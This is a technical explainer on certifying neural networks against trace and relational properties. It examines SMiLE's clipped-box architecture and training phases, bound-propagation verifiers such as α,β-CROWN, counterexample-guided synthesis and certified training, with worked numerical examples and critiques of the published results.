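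For trace properties, SMiLE needs another measure of violation. Francobaldi's thesis uses the smallest shift of the output that makes it satisfy the rule. If the rule is 2y ≤ 1 and the output is y = 0.8, the output has to move down by 0.3. For linear rules, the thesis simplifies the calculation by measuring how far the left side exceeds the right instead, which in this example is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. A bound on this excess would here be twice as large as a bound on the shift, so the reader has to know which one the search maximised.

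### Stopping the search early

Training calls the generator many times, and finding the worst violation each time would be slow. An earlier version of SMiLE, for trace properties, always completed the search, which Francobaldi and colleagues found impractical for relational properties. A smaller violation is still useful for training, but proving that no violation exists requires at least one complete search.

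The generator gives the solver a time limit and extends it only when necessary. The solver runs until the limit, and the generator then checks the result. If the solver has found a counterexample or proved that none exists, the generator stops. Otherwise, it doubles the limit and the solver continues from where it left off. For example, a first limit of 10 seconds would be followed by limits of 20, 40 and 80 seconds. The generator also stops after a maximum number of rounds. In every case, it returns the best dual bound so far.

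Stopping at the first counterexample can leave a very loose bound. In the two-neuron example with f ≤ 0.8, such a search would return a violation of 0.1 and a dual bound of 1.2. The bound is correct, since no input violates the property by more than 1.2, but a few more splits would have brought it much closer to 0.2. The search can also run out of time without finding a counterexample. For f ≤ 1, intervals on 1,000 cells give a bound of 0.001 and no counterexample, so the result is undecided even though the property holds.

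It's unclear how tight SMiLE's positive bounds are meant to be. According to the supplement, the generator finds the worst counterexample during posttraining, the final phase that removes remaining violations. But the algorithm printed there stops at any counterexample, with no exception for posttraining. If the code follows the printed version, a positive ViolBound could be far above the largest violation that even the overapproximation allows. This doesn't affect a bound of zero, because the solver must rule out every part of the search space before it can report that the problem is infeasible.

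### Bound-propagation verifiers

Many current verifiers use branch and bound without a mixed-integer solver, and α,β-CROWN is one of the best known. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that mixed-integer methods scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors (GPUs), and only suit certain kinds of network, such as relatively shallow ones with ReLU units. α,β-CROWN instead computes its ceilings by bound propagation, which takes about as long as one gradient calculation during training. It can process tens of thousands of parts at once and also handles functions such as sigmoid, sine and multiplication.

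The calculation starts at the output and works back to the input, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it. To find an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for a neuron that raises the output and the lower line for one that reduces it. For a neuron whose input s can have either sign, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle, from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line can be α · s for any α between 0 and 1.

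In the two-neuron network, the first neuron is exactly x and the second reduces the output, so

> f(x) ≤ x − α · (x − 1)

With α = 0, this gives f ≤ 2 on [0, 2], the same bound as intervals give. With α = 1, it gives f ≤ 1, which proves the third property on the whole domain without splitting it. Since the choice of α decides whether the proof succeeds, α-CROWN searches for a good value by gradient descent. Every α in the range gives a valid bound, so the search doesn't have to find the best one. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that the top two tools in the two most recent VNN-COMP competitions before its publication both relied on α-CROWN.

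Adjusting α cannot fully replace splitting. For the spike network, α = 0 on the middle neuron gives an upper bound of 9.8, and α = 1 gives 10.2. The best α, 0.49, gives 4.998, the same bound as the linear program.

α,β-CROWN usually works in stages. It first runs an attack on the real network, which may disprove the property in a short time. If the attack fails, it propagates bounds once over the whole domain. Only if these bounds are too loose does it start splitting, with further attacks on the smaller parts. In the version for control problems that Li and colleagues describe, it splits the input ranges. The simplest rule cuts the widest range in half. A rule that often works better multiplies each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, and splits the input with the highest result.

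Because these attacks run on the complete network, any counterexample they find is real, unlike those from SMiLE's generator. The verifier answers "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out first, "unknown". It can also return the bounds themselves, or minimise a function and use the certified lower bound to show how far the best solution found could be from the true minimum. With the signs reversed, the lower bound and the best value found are the dual bound and the incumbent of a search for the largest violation.

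## How does SMiLE adjust a network until the bound is zero?

A verifier can prove that a network breaks a rule, but it doesn't repair the network. SMiLE searches for counterexamples during training, changes the weights to remove the ones it finds, and stops when the search proves that none remain. The search runs many times, so Francobaldi and colleagues start from a network design that makes it fast.

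### A box inside the network

SMiLE can adapt most networks, because they already end in a linear layer. That layer becomes the output function g, and all the layers before it form the backbone h. A clipping step between them keeps each number in the embedding z within the limits from the auxiliary models h_low and h_high:

> clip(z) = max(h_low(x), min(h_high(x), z))
>
> f(x) = g(clip(h(x)))

For each input, the auxiliary models define a box with one interval for each number in the embedding. The clipped embedding lies in this box whatever the backbone computes, so the network's output is always one that g can produce from a point in the box. If the rule allows every such output for every input, the network obeys the rule. Proving this requires only g, h_low and h_high.

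Suppose x runs from 0 to 1, the embedding is a single number, h_low(x) = 0.5x, h_high(x) = 0.5x + 0.2, and g(z) = 2z + 1. The output then lies between x + 1 and x + 1.4, so it never exceeds 2.4. This bound holds for a backbone of any size, and it would still hold if someone swapped the backbone after certification. Accuracy does depend on the backbone, because clipping changes the prediction whenever the backbone's embedding falls outside the box.

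Developers can choose how complex the auxiliary models are, from constants to linear functions to small networks. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024), who introduced the method in *SMLE*, point out that the check takes only polynomial time when the auxiliary models and the rules are linear. The backbone can also contain layers that would be hard to write as linear constraints, such as the recurrent LSTM layer in one of their forecasting networks.

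Francobaldi's thesis measures how much time this saves. It compares a search that uses only the box with an exact search of the whole SMiLE network and an exact search of an ordinary network made of h and g alone, each with a limit of 300 seconds. The box search always finished, and its running time didn't depend on the size of the backbone. The exact search of the ordinary network was intractable for medium-sized backbones, although even the largest backbone had only 72 ReLU neurons. The exact search of the SMiLE network finished more often than that of the ordinary network, despite the extra parts, as long as the auxiliary models were linear.

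### The first version repaired only the output layer

The 2024 version handles only trace properties and uses projected gradient descent. An ordinary gradient step improves the predictions but may violate the property, so a second step, the projection, moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy it, as measured by the sum of squared weight changes.

An exact projection would have to consider every weight and every input. Francobaldi and Lombardi simplify the problem by changing only the weights of g and requiring the rule to hold only at counterexamples the search has already found. For linear rules, this gives a quadratic program solvable in polynomial time.

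For example, suppose g(z) = 2z, the box runs from 0 to 1, and the output must not exceed 1. The worst counterexample is z = 1, where the output is 2. The smallest repair lowers the weight and the bias by 0.5 each, which gives g(z) = 1.5z − 0.5. The output is then 1 at z = 1 and below 1 everywhere else in the box.

A repair at one point can leave a violation elsewhere or create a new one. During the main training phase, the program therefore runs one search and one projection after every gradient step. Once this phase ends, it stops fitting the data and alternates searches with projections until it finds no counterexample or reaches a step limit. It also keeps a short queue of recent counterexamples and repairs them together, so that fixing one doesn't undo the repair of another. A queue length of one was enough for linear rules, and a length of ten was enough for rules that forbid certain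 combinations of labels.

### Results on trace properties

The thesis tests this version on three kinds of rule:

- **Safety.** The networks learn powers of the sum of their inputs, such as the cube and the fourth power. Each randomly generated rule requires the outputs to meet certain linear limits whenever the inputs meet others. These rules often contradict the data.
- **Stability.** The networks forecast the next four values of a real time series from the last eight. Consecutive forecasts may not differ by more than a limit taken from the series itself, such as its largest past jump.
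- **Exclusiveness.** The networks can give each item several labels, but never two that rarely occur together in the data.

| Experiment | Tasks | Rules per task | Models | Average R² | Models with U = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 6 | 54 | 0.819 | 54 |
| Stability | 25 | 3 | 75 | 0.958 | 75 |
| Exclusiveness | 5 | 3 | 15 | not applicable | 15 |

R² is the share of the variation in the test data that the predictions explain, and a perfect score is 1. All 144 models in the main comparison reached a bound of zero. The low average for safety is partly due to the rules, because any network that satisfies a rule must make errors wherever the data contradict it.

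In the stability and exclusiveness experiments, the rules apply to every input and the auxiliary models are constants, so all inputs share the same box. This makes the proof easier, because it only has to show that g maps this one box to allowed outputs. In the safety experiment, both the rule and the box depend on the input. The thesis also adds a selector there to send inputs that don't meet condition Q through a separate, unclipped output layer.

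PreProcess, one of the alternatives in the comparison, corrects the training data to obey the rule and then trains an ordinary network. SMiLE uses the same corrected data, but the data alone do not guarantee that a network obeys the rule. On the hardest safety rules, the PreProcess networks still broke the rule on almost 20% of test inputs on average, and on more than half in the worst cases. PostProcess corrects each prediction after the network makes it. This guarantees that predictions obey the rule, but for exclusiveness each correction is a hard optimisation problem, which made prediction up to 8,192 times slower than with PreProcess. SMiLE was only about twice as slow as PreProcess.

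For these three experiments, the thesis gives running times for verification and prediction but not for training. It does give training times for a relational task, recognising handwritten zeros under a robustness rule. SMiLE took 7,717 seconds on average, about 57 times as long as the 136 seconds for a network trained without the rule.

### Why the same repair fails for pairs of inputs

The first version accepts relational properties with little change, but Francobaldi and colleagues found it "completely inadequate" for them. Clipping usually hurts accuracy, so ordinary training widens the boxes by moving h_low and h_high apart. A wide box can be acceptable for a trace property if g maps every point in it to an allowed output. For a relational property, however, the search chooses one point in the box for x' and another in the box for x'', and these can be at opposite corners even when the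 two inputs are almost identical.

Suppose the embedding has eight numbers, each interval has width 1, and each weight in g is 0.5. Two points at opposite corners of the same box give outputs that differ by 8 × 0.5 = 4. If the rule allows a difference of at most 0.2 and the repair can change only g, the weights must shrink twentyfold, to 0.025. Changing the bias doesn't help, because it shifts both outputs equally. In the experiments, this kind of repair made g almost constant, so the network satisfied the rule but could no longer predict much.

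A better repair also narrows the boxes by changing h_low and h_high. The exact version of this repair multiplies unknown weights by unknown embedding values and needs binary variables for the clipping. The thesis reports that solving it to optimality was intractable in preliminary experiments. The 2026 version therefore replaces the exact projection with gradient steps and divides training into three phases.

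### Pretraining stops the bounds from crossing

Narrowing the boxes makes the lower limit more likely to rise above the upper one. When that happens, the network uses h_low and the proof remains valid. But the output no longer depends on the backbone or h_high, so the prediction error provides no gradient for correcting either, and training can fail.

The first version pretrained the network for accuracy alone. This tended to produce boxes that were wide for some inputs and narrow for others, and a repair that narrowed the wide ones could make the limits cross in the narrow ones. The new pretraining phase prevents this by minimising a sum of errors:

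> error of the full network + error of g(h(x)) + error of g(h_low(x)) + error of g(h_high(x)) + λ_box · (amount by which h(x) lies outside the box)

The backbone and both auxiliary models must all predict the target through the same output layer, which keeps them close together and makes the boxes more even. The last term is zero only if h(x) lies between h_low(x) and h_high(x), so when it is zero, the limits can't have crossed at x. But the term applies only to the training data, so the limits may still cross elsewhere.

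### Training puts a growing price on the violation

In the main training phase, the loss combines accuracy with the current counterexample:

> loss = prediction error + λ_box · (box penalty) + λ_prop · (violation of the counterexample)

During training, λ_box stays fixed, but λ_prop starts at 0. After each gradient step on the network's weights, the program increases λ_prop by a learning rate times the violation. The violation is never negative, so λ_prop never falls. If the rate is 0.1 and the violation stays at 0.5, λ_prop grows by 0.05 per step and reaches 5 after 100 steps. The longer a violation persists, the more weight the loss gives it relative to accuracy. This method is called dual ascent because it adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss and λ_prop to raise it.

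The program keeps the same counterexample until the network no longer violates the rule on it, then searches for another. This avoids many searches. According to Francobaldi and colleagues, it also reduces the zigzag of the first version, in which each gradient step could undo part of the previous projection.

The search returns a counterexample made up of two inputs and a point in each of their boxes. Because g is linear, the worst points are always corners, where each embedding number equals either its lower or its upper limit. If the program stored these points as fixed numbers, training could remove the counterexample without making real progress.

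In the earlier example with a single embedding number, the search returned 0.8 for x' (its upper limit) and 0.3 for x'' (its lower limit), and the rule allowed a difference of 0.2. If the program stored these two numbers, lowering the upper limit for x' from 0.8 to just 0.799 would put the stored point outside its box. The next search would return 0.799 and 0.3, with a violation of 0.299, and training would need hundreds of searches to remove a single fault.

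SMiLE instead stores which limits the points use, here the upper limit for x' and the lower limit for x'', and recalculates them from the current weights at each step. The violation then disappears only when h_high(x') − h_low(x'') is at most 0.2, for example when training has moved both limits by 0.15, to 0.65 and 0.45. Recalculating the limits also provides a gradient for training the auxiliary models, because fixed numbers wouldn't change with their weights.

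### Posttraining removes what is left

The main phase rarely brings the bound to zero because it has to balance the rule against accuracy, but the remaining violations are usually small. Posttraining then stops using the data and alternates between searching for a counterexample with the generator and removing it with a short run of dual ascent. The dual ascent adjusts the weights of g, h_low and h_high but leaves the backbone unchanged. Its loss replaces the prediction error with the squared distance from the weights before the repair, which keeps the change small. The loop stops once the solver proves that the search problem is infeasible.

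A small change in the weights can still cause a large loss of accuracy. Posttraining has no data for measuring that loss, so developers need to test the accuracy again afterwards.

Francobaldi and colleagues illustrate the three phases with a network that learns y = x³ under a robustness rule. For inputs up to 0.1 apart, the rule lets the output change by at most half the largest change that x³ makes between such inputs. After pretraining, the backbone and both auxiliary models give similar curves. During training, the box widens where the curve is shallow enough to obey the rule, which lets the backbone fit the curve more closely there. Posttraining narrows the box again.

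The printed algorithm has a flaw that affects positive bounds. Each round of posttraining first runs the search, which gives the bound, and then changes the weights. If the rounds run out before the search becomes infeasible, the algorithm returns the latest weights with a bound calculated for the previous ones. The last change may have created a larger violation elsewhere, so the bound isn't certified for the returned network. Running the search once more at the end would fix this. A bound of zero is unaffected because the loop stops before changing the weights again.

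### The monotonicity experiment

To test the new version on data that break the rule, Francobaldi and colleagues trained increasing networks on nine functions of the form

> y = x + α · sin(ωx)

with α = 2, 3 or 4 and ω = 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The slope is 1 + αω · cos(ωx), which becomes negative somewhere if αω is greater than 1. This is true of eight of the nine functions. The exception is α = 2 with ω = 0.4, which already increases everywhere.

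The thesis repeats the experiment with ω = 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so all nine functions break the rule. In the most extreme case, α = 4 and ω = 1, the function falls from about 5.7 to 0.6 between x = 1.8 and x = 4.5. Each task had 800 training points and 200 test points, with x between −10 and 10. The backbone had 160 ReLU neurons and each auxiliary model had 32. A search over two inputs therefore covers 128 auxiliary neurons and leaves out 320 backbone neurons.

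All nine models in each version reached a bound of zero. In the thesis, R² was between 0.96 and 0.99 for α = 2 and between 0.91 and 0.97 for α = 4. The networks follow the function where it rises and flatten out where it falls, which is about the best fit possible for an increasing function.

However, the two versions state different rules. The 2026 paper requires f(x') ≤ f(x'') whenever x' ≤ x''. The thesis requires only f(x') ≤ f(x'') + ε, with a small tolerance ε whose value it does not give. It explains that the exact rule is so restrictive because it also applies when x' and x'' are the same input. The search can then choose two different points in the same box, and it finds a violation unless g gives the same output for every point in the box.

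If g is constant on each box, as the exact rule requires, the backbone has no effect on the output, and the auxiliary models make every prediction. So if the nine networks in the 2026 paper passed a check of the exact rule, their backbones contributed nothing beyond the solver's numerical tolerance. If the experiment used a larger tolerance, as in the thesis, the certificate proves a slightly weaker property than the one in the paper.

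### No proof that training reaches zero

The thesis states that theory doesn't guarantee convergence to zero violation. It cites classical results under which dual ascent approaches a local optimum, but a local optimum of the loss can still violate the rule. Each repair also addresses only one counterexample, and there is no proof that the repairs will end. Francobaldi and Lombardi also say they have not analysed the convergence of the first version in detail.

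Every final model in the published results reached a bound of zero, including 144 for trace properties and 39 in the 2026 relational experiments (nine for monotonicity, 15 for robustness and 15 for fairness). The failures that the thesis describes occurred in earlier designs, for example when the limits crossed during training.

This record is encouraging, but it doesn't give a success rate for new problems. The team chose the training settings and the limits for the fairness rules after pilot experiments. In the 2024 experiments, they trained each model only once per task and rule, so the results don't show how much the outcome depends on the random starting weights.

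A solution also always exists for these relational rules, because setting all the weights in g to zero gives a constant network, which satisfies them all. It is harder to bring the bound to zero with a network that still predicts well.

### Other ways to train until no counterexample remains

DeepSaDe, which Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel published in 2024, also adjusts the weights during training to guarantee a trace property, but it does not cover relational properties. As Francobaldi and colleagues describe it, the method solves a quantified satisfiability problem to find weights that satisfy the property for all inputs at once. SMiLE replaces this single, harder problem with a series of searches and repairs.

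Counterexample-guided synthesis changes the training data instead of correcting the weights directly. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, use the following loop:

1. Train an ordinary ReLU network.
2. Search the whole network for up to 50 counterexamples with an exact solver, and stop if the solver proves that there are none.
3. Keep the input of each counterexample, but change its output by the smallest amount that makes it obey the rule.
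4. Sample 20 more points around each corrected example, and add those that obey the rule to the training data.
5. Train a new network from random starting weights.

There is no overapproximation here, so every counterexample is real. But the solver has to handle every neuron, and the networks in the experiments had only 54 to 100. The networks scored how appropriate eight actions would be for a household robot, given 28 facts about the room. One rule required mopping to be the least appropriate action when a child is within 0.6 metres. The other was relational and required mopping near a person to score no higher than mopping near an animal, however else the two scenes differed.

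Zavatteri and colleagues tried five network shapes and three learning rates for each rule, and all 30 runs ended with a certified network.

| Rule | Rounds | Total time | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mopping near a child | 16 to 65 | 14 minutes to 2.5 hours | 0.059 to 0.066 | 0.061 to 0.067 |
| Mopping near a person or an animal | 2 to 136 | 43 seconds to 14.3 hours | 0.059 to 0.063 | 0.066 to 0.161 |

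Retraining took most of the time because each round starts from scratch. The slowest run for the relational rule took 136 rounds and raised the test error from 0.06 to 0.161. In 12 of the 15 runs for the first rule, the error rose only slightly, to 0.066 or 0.067, whatever the shape of the network. Because these values are so similar, many of the networks may have become almost constant, as g did in the first version of SMiLE, but we can't tell from the reported errors alone.

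These results also qualify a claim in the 2026 SMiLE paper that no earlier method could enforce general relational properties with full guarantees. Zavatteri and colleagues had already certified one such property, although only on small ReLU networks.

They have no unconditional proof that their loop succeeds either. They note that it could run forever, producing new counterexamples each time, even when a suitable network exists. They argue from results in learning theory that it ends with high probability if the network is large enough. They leave a firm guarantee for particular classes of rules to future work.

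## What does the overapproximation cost the network?

SMiLE's search leaves out the backbone, so some of its counterexamples are false. When someone checks a finished network, a false counterexample only leaves the result undecided. It does more harm in training, because the program changes the weights to remove every counterexample, real or false. The network then has to obey a stricter rule than the property. Francobaldi and colleagues call this over-enforcement. Francobaldi and Lombardi call the loss of completeness "less problematic" in training, which is true in the sense that the weights can keep changing until the search finds no counterexamples.

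For a trace property, the two rules are

> property: for every allowed x, R holds of f(x)
>
> SMiLE: for every allowed x and every z in the box at x, R holds of g(z)

The second rule covers every possible backbone, although the network contains only one.

Suppose x runs from 0 to 1, the backbone produces the two numbers x and 1 − x, and g adds them. The output is always 1, which satisfies the rule y ≤ 1.2. But if both intervals of the box run from 0 to 1, the search can choose the point (1, 1), where g outputs 2. The smallest repair of g, as in the first version of SMiLE, lowers both weights and the bias by about 0.27 each. The search then finds no violation, but the real output has dropped from 1 to about 0.47, even though it never broke the rule. A better repair, g(z) = 0.2 · z1 + 0.2 · z2 + 0.8, also passes the search and keeps the output at 1. Further training on the data might find it,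 but posttraining doesn't favor it because it doesn't use the data.

### False counterexamples on a safety task

Francobaldi's thesis measures how often the search goes wrong on one of the safety tasks, which has two inputs. The embedding had eight numbers, and the smallest backbone was a single linear layer. Francobaldi trained these networks without enforcing any rule, to see how ordinary training affects the box.

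The boxes grew because a wider box clips less. Francobaldi then tried three penalties on box size, each of which shrank the boxes. The validation loss curve stayed much the same, except that one penalty slightly slowed convergence on the smallest backbone.

He next searched each network for violations of ten rules and checked whether the real network broke the rule at the input the search returned. About 15% of the counterexamples were false after ordinary training, but the share fell below 2% with the two best penalties.

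That share is better evidence than the size of the box, which depends on an arbitrary scale. If we halve every embedding number and its limits, then double the weights of g, the box becomes half as wide, but the network computes the same outputs and the search finds the same violations.

The 15% figure is still a poor guide to how much the overapproximation harms training. These networks had never trained against the rules, and the rules often contradict the data, so real violations were easy to find. Training against the rules removes those violations. Once a network obeys a rule everywhere, every counterexample the search still finds is false, and any further change to the weights over-enforces the rule.

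An exact search would avoid false counterexamples, but it often runs out of time. For large backbones with nonlinear auxiliary models, exact search of the whole SMiLE network often ended without finding any solution.

### Simple auxiliary models suffice for trace properties

Francobaldi argues in the thesis that the auxiliary models need little expressive power, because the backbone computes the embedding and they only have to locate it roughly. The experiments on trace properties support this. The table gives the average R² over all tasks and rules as Francobaldi varied one part of the network at a time.

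| Part varied | Safety | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Constant auxiliary models | 0.814 | 0.958 |
| Linear auxiliary models | 0.819 | 0.953 |
| Small backbone | 0.819 | 0.962 |
| Large backbone | 0.823 | 0.958 |

The first row is the most informative. The auxiliary model in the stability experiment was constant, so the backbone must have produced all the variation in the forecasts, which still explained about 96% of the variation in the test data. A backbone with a recurrent LSTM layer reached 0.950.

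For example, if a forecast must stay between 0 and 100, the box can cover nearly that whole range, and the backbone's output can vary freely inside it. Relational rules, however, limit how wide the box can be.

### Two outputs for one input

For monotonicity, robustness and fairness, the search can set x' = x'' = x, because a difference of zero is always within the input limits. It can still choose two different points in the box at x. A real network gives only one output for each input, so every such counterexample is false, but training has to remove it anyway.

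We can compute the largest violation of this kind exactly. Let w1, …, wn be the weights of g, and let di(x) be the width of the box at x in its i-th number, counted as zero where the limits have crossed. For each number with a positive weight, the search takes the upper limit for one copy and the lower limit for the other. For a negative weight it does the reverse. The two outputs then differ by

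> W(x) = |w1| · d1(x) + … + |wn| · dn(x)

If the rule lets outputs differ by at most ε, a bound of zero requires

> W(x) ≤ ε for every x in the domain

The thesis makes this argument only for monotonicity with ε = 0, where it calls the result "overly restrictive". The general condition follows from the same formulation, and it has a consequence for the predictions. The clipped embedding always lies between h_low(x) and a point at most di(x) higher in each number, so

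> |f(x) − g(h_low(x))| ≤ W(x) ≤ ε

The output of a certified network is always within ε of the output of one small auxiliary model passed through g. This holds for any backbone, even where the limits have crossed, because the network then uses h_low.

Pairs of different inputs tighten the condition further. Let m(x) be the midpoint of the outputs that g can produce from the box at x. For robustness and fairness, a bound of zero requires every allowed pair to satisfy

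> |m(x') − m(x'')| + (W(x') + W(x'')) / 2 ≤ ε

The first term is how far the box moves between the two inputs, and the second is the average width. Their sum can be at most ε. If the auxiliary models follow a steep trend, they leave less of ε for the backbone.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose x runs from 0 to 1, and outputs may differ by at most 0.2 when their inputs are up to 0.1 apart. The embedding is a single number, g(z) = z, and the auxiliary models are parallel lines with slope s. The condition becomes 0.1 · |s| + W ≤ 0.2.

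| Slope of the auxiliary models | Widest possible box |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 |

Now suppose the target is a tent function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its slope is 2 or −2, so it changes by at most 0.2 over any distance of 0.1 and satisfies the rule. An ordinary network with two ReLU neurons can reproduce it exactly.

A SMiLE network with linear auxiliary models can't reproduce the tent exactly. Its best choice is a flat band from 0.4 to 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.4 at the peak and at both ends. Without a backbone, the best straight line is the constant 0.5, whose largest error is 0.5. So adding a backbone that could represent the whole tent reduces the largest error only from 0.5 to 0.4. Auxiliary lines that aren't parallel do no better, since the output still has to stay within a band of width 0.2 along a straight line.

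### How much freedom the backbone had in the experiments

In the monotonicity experiment, ε was zero or a small tolerance, so the backbone could barely change the output. The good fits don't show that it had a larger effect, because each auxiliary model, with one input and 32 ReLU neurons, could represent a curve of up to 33 straight pieces on its own. Even in the hardest task, the target has only about three waves between −10 and 10.

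In the digit task, the auxiliary models are linear, so g(h_low(x)) is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels plus a constant. The certified logit stays within ε of that value on every image.

This also affects the defence that Francobaldi and colleagues build on the certificate to protect against attacks. A permitted change to the image moves the logit by at most ε, so the defence accepts a prediction as safe only if the logit is above ε or below −ε, where such a change can't flip its sign. The linear function is also within ε of the logit, so the two have the same sign on every image the defence accepts. A linear classifier therefore assigns all of those images the same class as the network does, including the ones counted in the verified accuracies of 90% to 98%.

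The backbone can still push a logit out of the zone between −ε and ε, so that the defence accepts more images, and it can classify the images that the defence doesn't accept.

Fairness is the clearest case of over-enforcement. The property limits only the effect of race, so even with ε = 0 it allows any function of the other features. But the SMiLE certificate ties the whole prediction to the auxiliary models, which in these experiments had four ReLU neurons each, for datasets with 12, 33 and 100 inputs.

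How much this matters depends on ε. For the law school data, the loosest rule has ε = 5. A logit from −2.5 to 2.5 corresponds to probabilities from about 8% to 92%, so the backbone can still produce a wide range of predictions. For the Compas data on reoffending, the strictest rule has ε = 0.2, and a logit from −0.1 to 0.1 covers only 47.5% to 52.5%. The thesis reports that SMiLE matched the accuracy of ordinary networks on fairness. Where ε is small, the match may only mean that four hidden neurons do well on these datasets.

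Francobaldi and colleagues do not report the accuracy of g(h_low(x)) alone in any relational experiment, and they compare auxiliary models only for trace properties. Their claim that the backbone supplies the expressive power is therefore well supported for trace properties but doubtful for relational ones with a small ε. Running each finished network with h_low in place of the backbone would take almost no effort and would settle the question.

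### A limit that comes from the property itself

Global robustness has another cost, which no change to the architecture can avoid. Take any two images with pixels between 0 and 1, and move from one to the other in equal steps along a straight line. No pixel changes by more than 1 in total, so with ⌈1/δ⌉ steps (1/δ rounded up), no pixel changes by more than δ in any step. Each step moves the logit by at most ε. It follows that

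> |f(x') − f(x'')| ≤ ⌈1/δ⌉ · ε for any two images

| δ | Steps | Largest difference in logits for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.025 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.050 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.075 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.100 | 10 | 10 |

The limit is mild for these values of δ, since logits from −5 to 5 already correspond to probabilities from 0.7% to 99.3%. The limit becomes severe for larger δ. To accept images of both classes, the defence needs one logit above ε and another below −ε, a difference of more than 2ε. At δ = 0.5, any two images are only two steps apart, so no network that satisfies the rule can produce both logits.

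The value of ε matters less than it seems. Multiplying the weights and bias of g by 4/3 turns a network certified for ε = 0.75 into one certified for ε = 1, without changing the classes it predicts or the images the defence accepts. The choice of ε can still affect training, because the loss depends on the size of the logits, but verified accuracy showed no clear trend as ε changed in the thesis's digit experiments.

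The box's output width counts against the same limit. Suppose δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, and the box has the same output width W everywhere. The linear midpoint can then vary by at most 10 · (1 − W) over all images, and the logit by at most 10 · (1 − W) + W. With W = 0, the logit can span the full 10, but the network is a linear classifier. With W = 0.5, it can span 5.5. With W = 1, the backbone has as much freedom as the rule permits, but the logit spans only 1, which is too little for the defence to accept images of both classes.

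Fairness and monotonicity impose no such limit on the overall range. A fair network's output may depend strongly on any feature except the protected one, and an increasing network's output may rise as steeply as needed to fit the data.

### Loosening the width condition

The simplest remedy is to use more expressive auxiliary models, which SMiLE already allows. In the tent example, two ReLU neurons let each auxiliary model match the target exactly. The error and the width of the box both fall to zero, so the backbone contributes nothing. The search also slows down as the auxiliary models grow, and the design would save no time if they had to be as large as the backbone.

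Forbidding pairs with x' = x'' would not help much. For robustness and monotonicity, the search could still choose two inputs a tiny distance apart, whose boxes are almost the same. For fairness with a binary protected feature, the two inputs would differ, but the condition above would still require the average width of their boxes to be at most ε.

A constraint that ties the two copies together could do more. Suppose we can prove that a change of up to δ in the input changes the backbone's i-th embedding number by at most κi. Clipping can't enlarge a difference beyond the largest change in the number itself, its lower limit or its upper limit. The search could therefore include the constraint

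> |zi' − zi''| ≤ max(κi, change in the lower limit, change in the upper limit)

In the tent example, a backbone that computes the tent has κ = 0.2. Even with a fixed box from 0 to 1, the constraint limits the difference between the two outputs to 0.2, so the bound is zero and the network reproduces the tent without error. For a deep convolutional backbone, it is difficult to prove a small enough κ, and a loose value would bring back most of the false counterexamples.

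An exact version is possible for fairness if the backbone doesn't receive the protected feature (here, race), because two people who differ only in that feature then have the same embedding before clipping. The search can use one shared embedding for both copies and clip it to each person's box. Race then affects the prediction only through the auxiliary models, and the box can be as wide as needed for accuracy, provided its limits change little with race. Describing the clipping would add some binary variables.

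A similar constraint for monotonicity would need an increasing backbone. Researchers have designed such networks by restricting the weights or activation functions, but a developer who has one can make the whole network increasing and skip the search.

The published method does not include these constraints. The thesis proposes other changes for future work, such as embeddings of different sizes and a new way to describe the box that might stop its limits from crossing. Neither would relax the condition W(x) ≤ ε, which applies to an embedding of any size. Tying the copies together would relax it, but the certificate would then depend on a fact about the backbone, so developers could no longer swap in an arbitrary one.

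## Can the certified bound itself serve as the training loss?

SMiLE trains on counterexamples and leaves the certified bound to a solver. Other methods train on the bound itself. Bound propagation makes this possible because it computes the bound with an explicit formula in the network's weights. For example, if x lies between l and u, a neuron's input w · x + b is at most

> max(w, 0) · u + min(w, 0) · l + b

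If w is positive, a small increase in w changes this limit by u times as much. Following such changes through all the layers gives each weight's effect on the final bound, so gradient descent can lower the bound as it would any other error. Researchers call training on this bound-based loss certified training.

### Zero loss on points and zero loss on cells

The simplest way to train a network towards a property is to use the sum of its violations at sampled points as the loss. A bound-based loss instead divides the whole domain into cells and adds up a certified upper bound on the violation in each cell. Both sums can reach zero, but only the sum over cells then proves the property. Since no bound is negative, a sum of zero means that every cell's bound is zero, so no input in the domain violates the property.

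The spike network from the earlier examples, which breaks its rule only between x = 0.50 and x = 0.52, shows the difference. On the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, both the loss and its gradient are 0, so training would leave the fault in place. The ten cells between the same points give these interval bounds:

| Cells | Largest real violation | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Five cells from 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 each |
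| One cell from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Four cells from 0.6 to 1 | 0 | 2.0 each |

The loss on the cells is 9.8, so training continues. But 8.0 of that comes from cells where the network obeys the rule. Training changes the weights to remove this false violation too, which is the same over-enforcement as in SMiLE. This also makes the network easier to verify, because its bounds become tighter. However, using a tighter method to compute the bounds can sometimes train a worse network.

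### From image classifiers to whole domains

Bound-based losses became popular through work on image classifiers. Gowal and colleagues studied interval bound training in 2018. This method lets every pixel in a training image change by up to δ, which defines a small box around the image. It passes the box through the network as intervals, then takes the lowest score the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest they allow for each other class. The loss is the ordinary classification error on these worst-case scores. Training starts with tiny boxes and gradually enlarges them, because larger boxes would make the intervals too loose at first.

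This can prove a network's robustness only around particular images, because the boxes don't cover the space between them.

*ART* (Lin and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to safety properties over whole regions. It covers each region with boxes, trains on the boxes' certified violations and on prediction accuracy, and splits boxes during training to tighten the bounds. Lin and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks Reluplex had checked after training, and reported that enforcing safety reduced accuracy only slightly. The bound penalty that Giraud and colleagues used for power grids is similar.

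### A bound-based loss for systems with random motion

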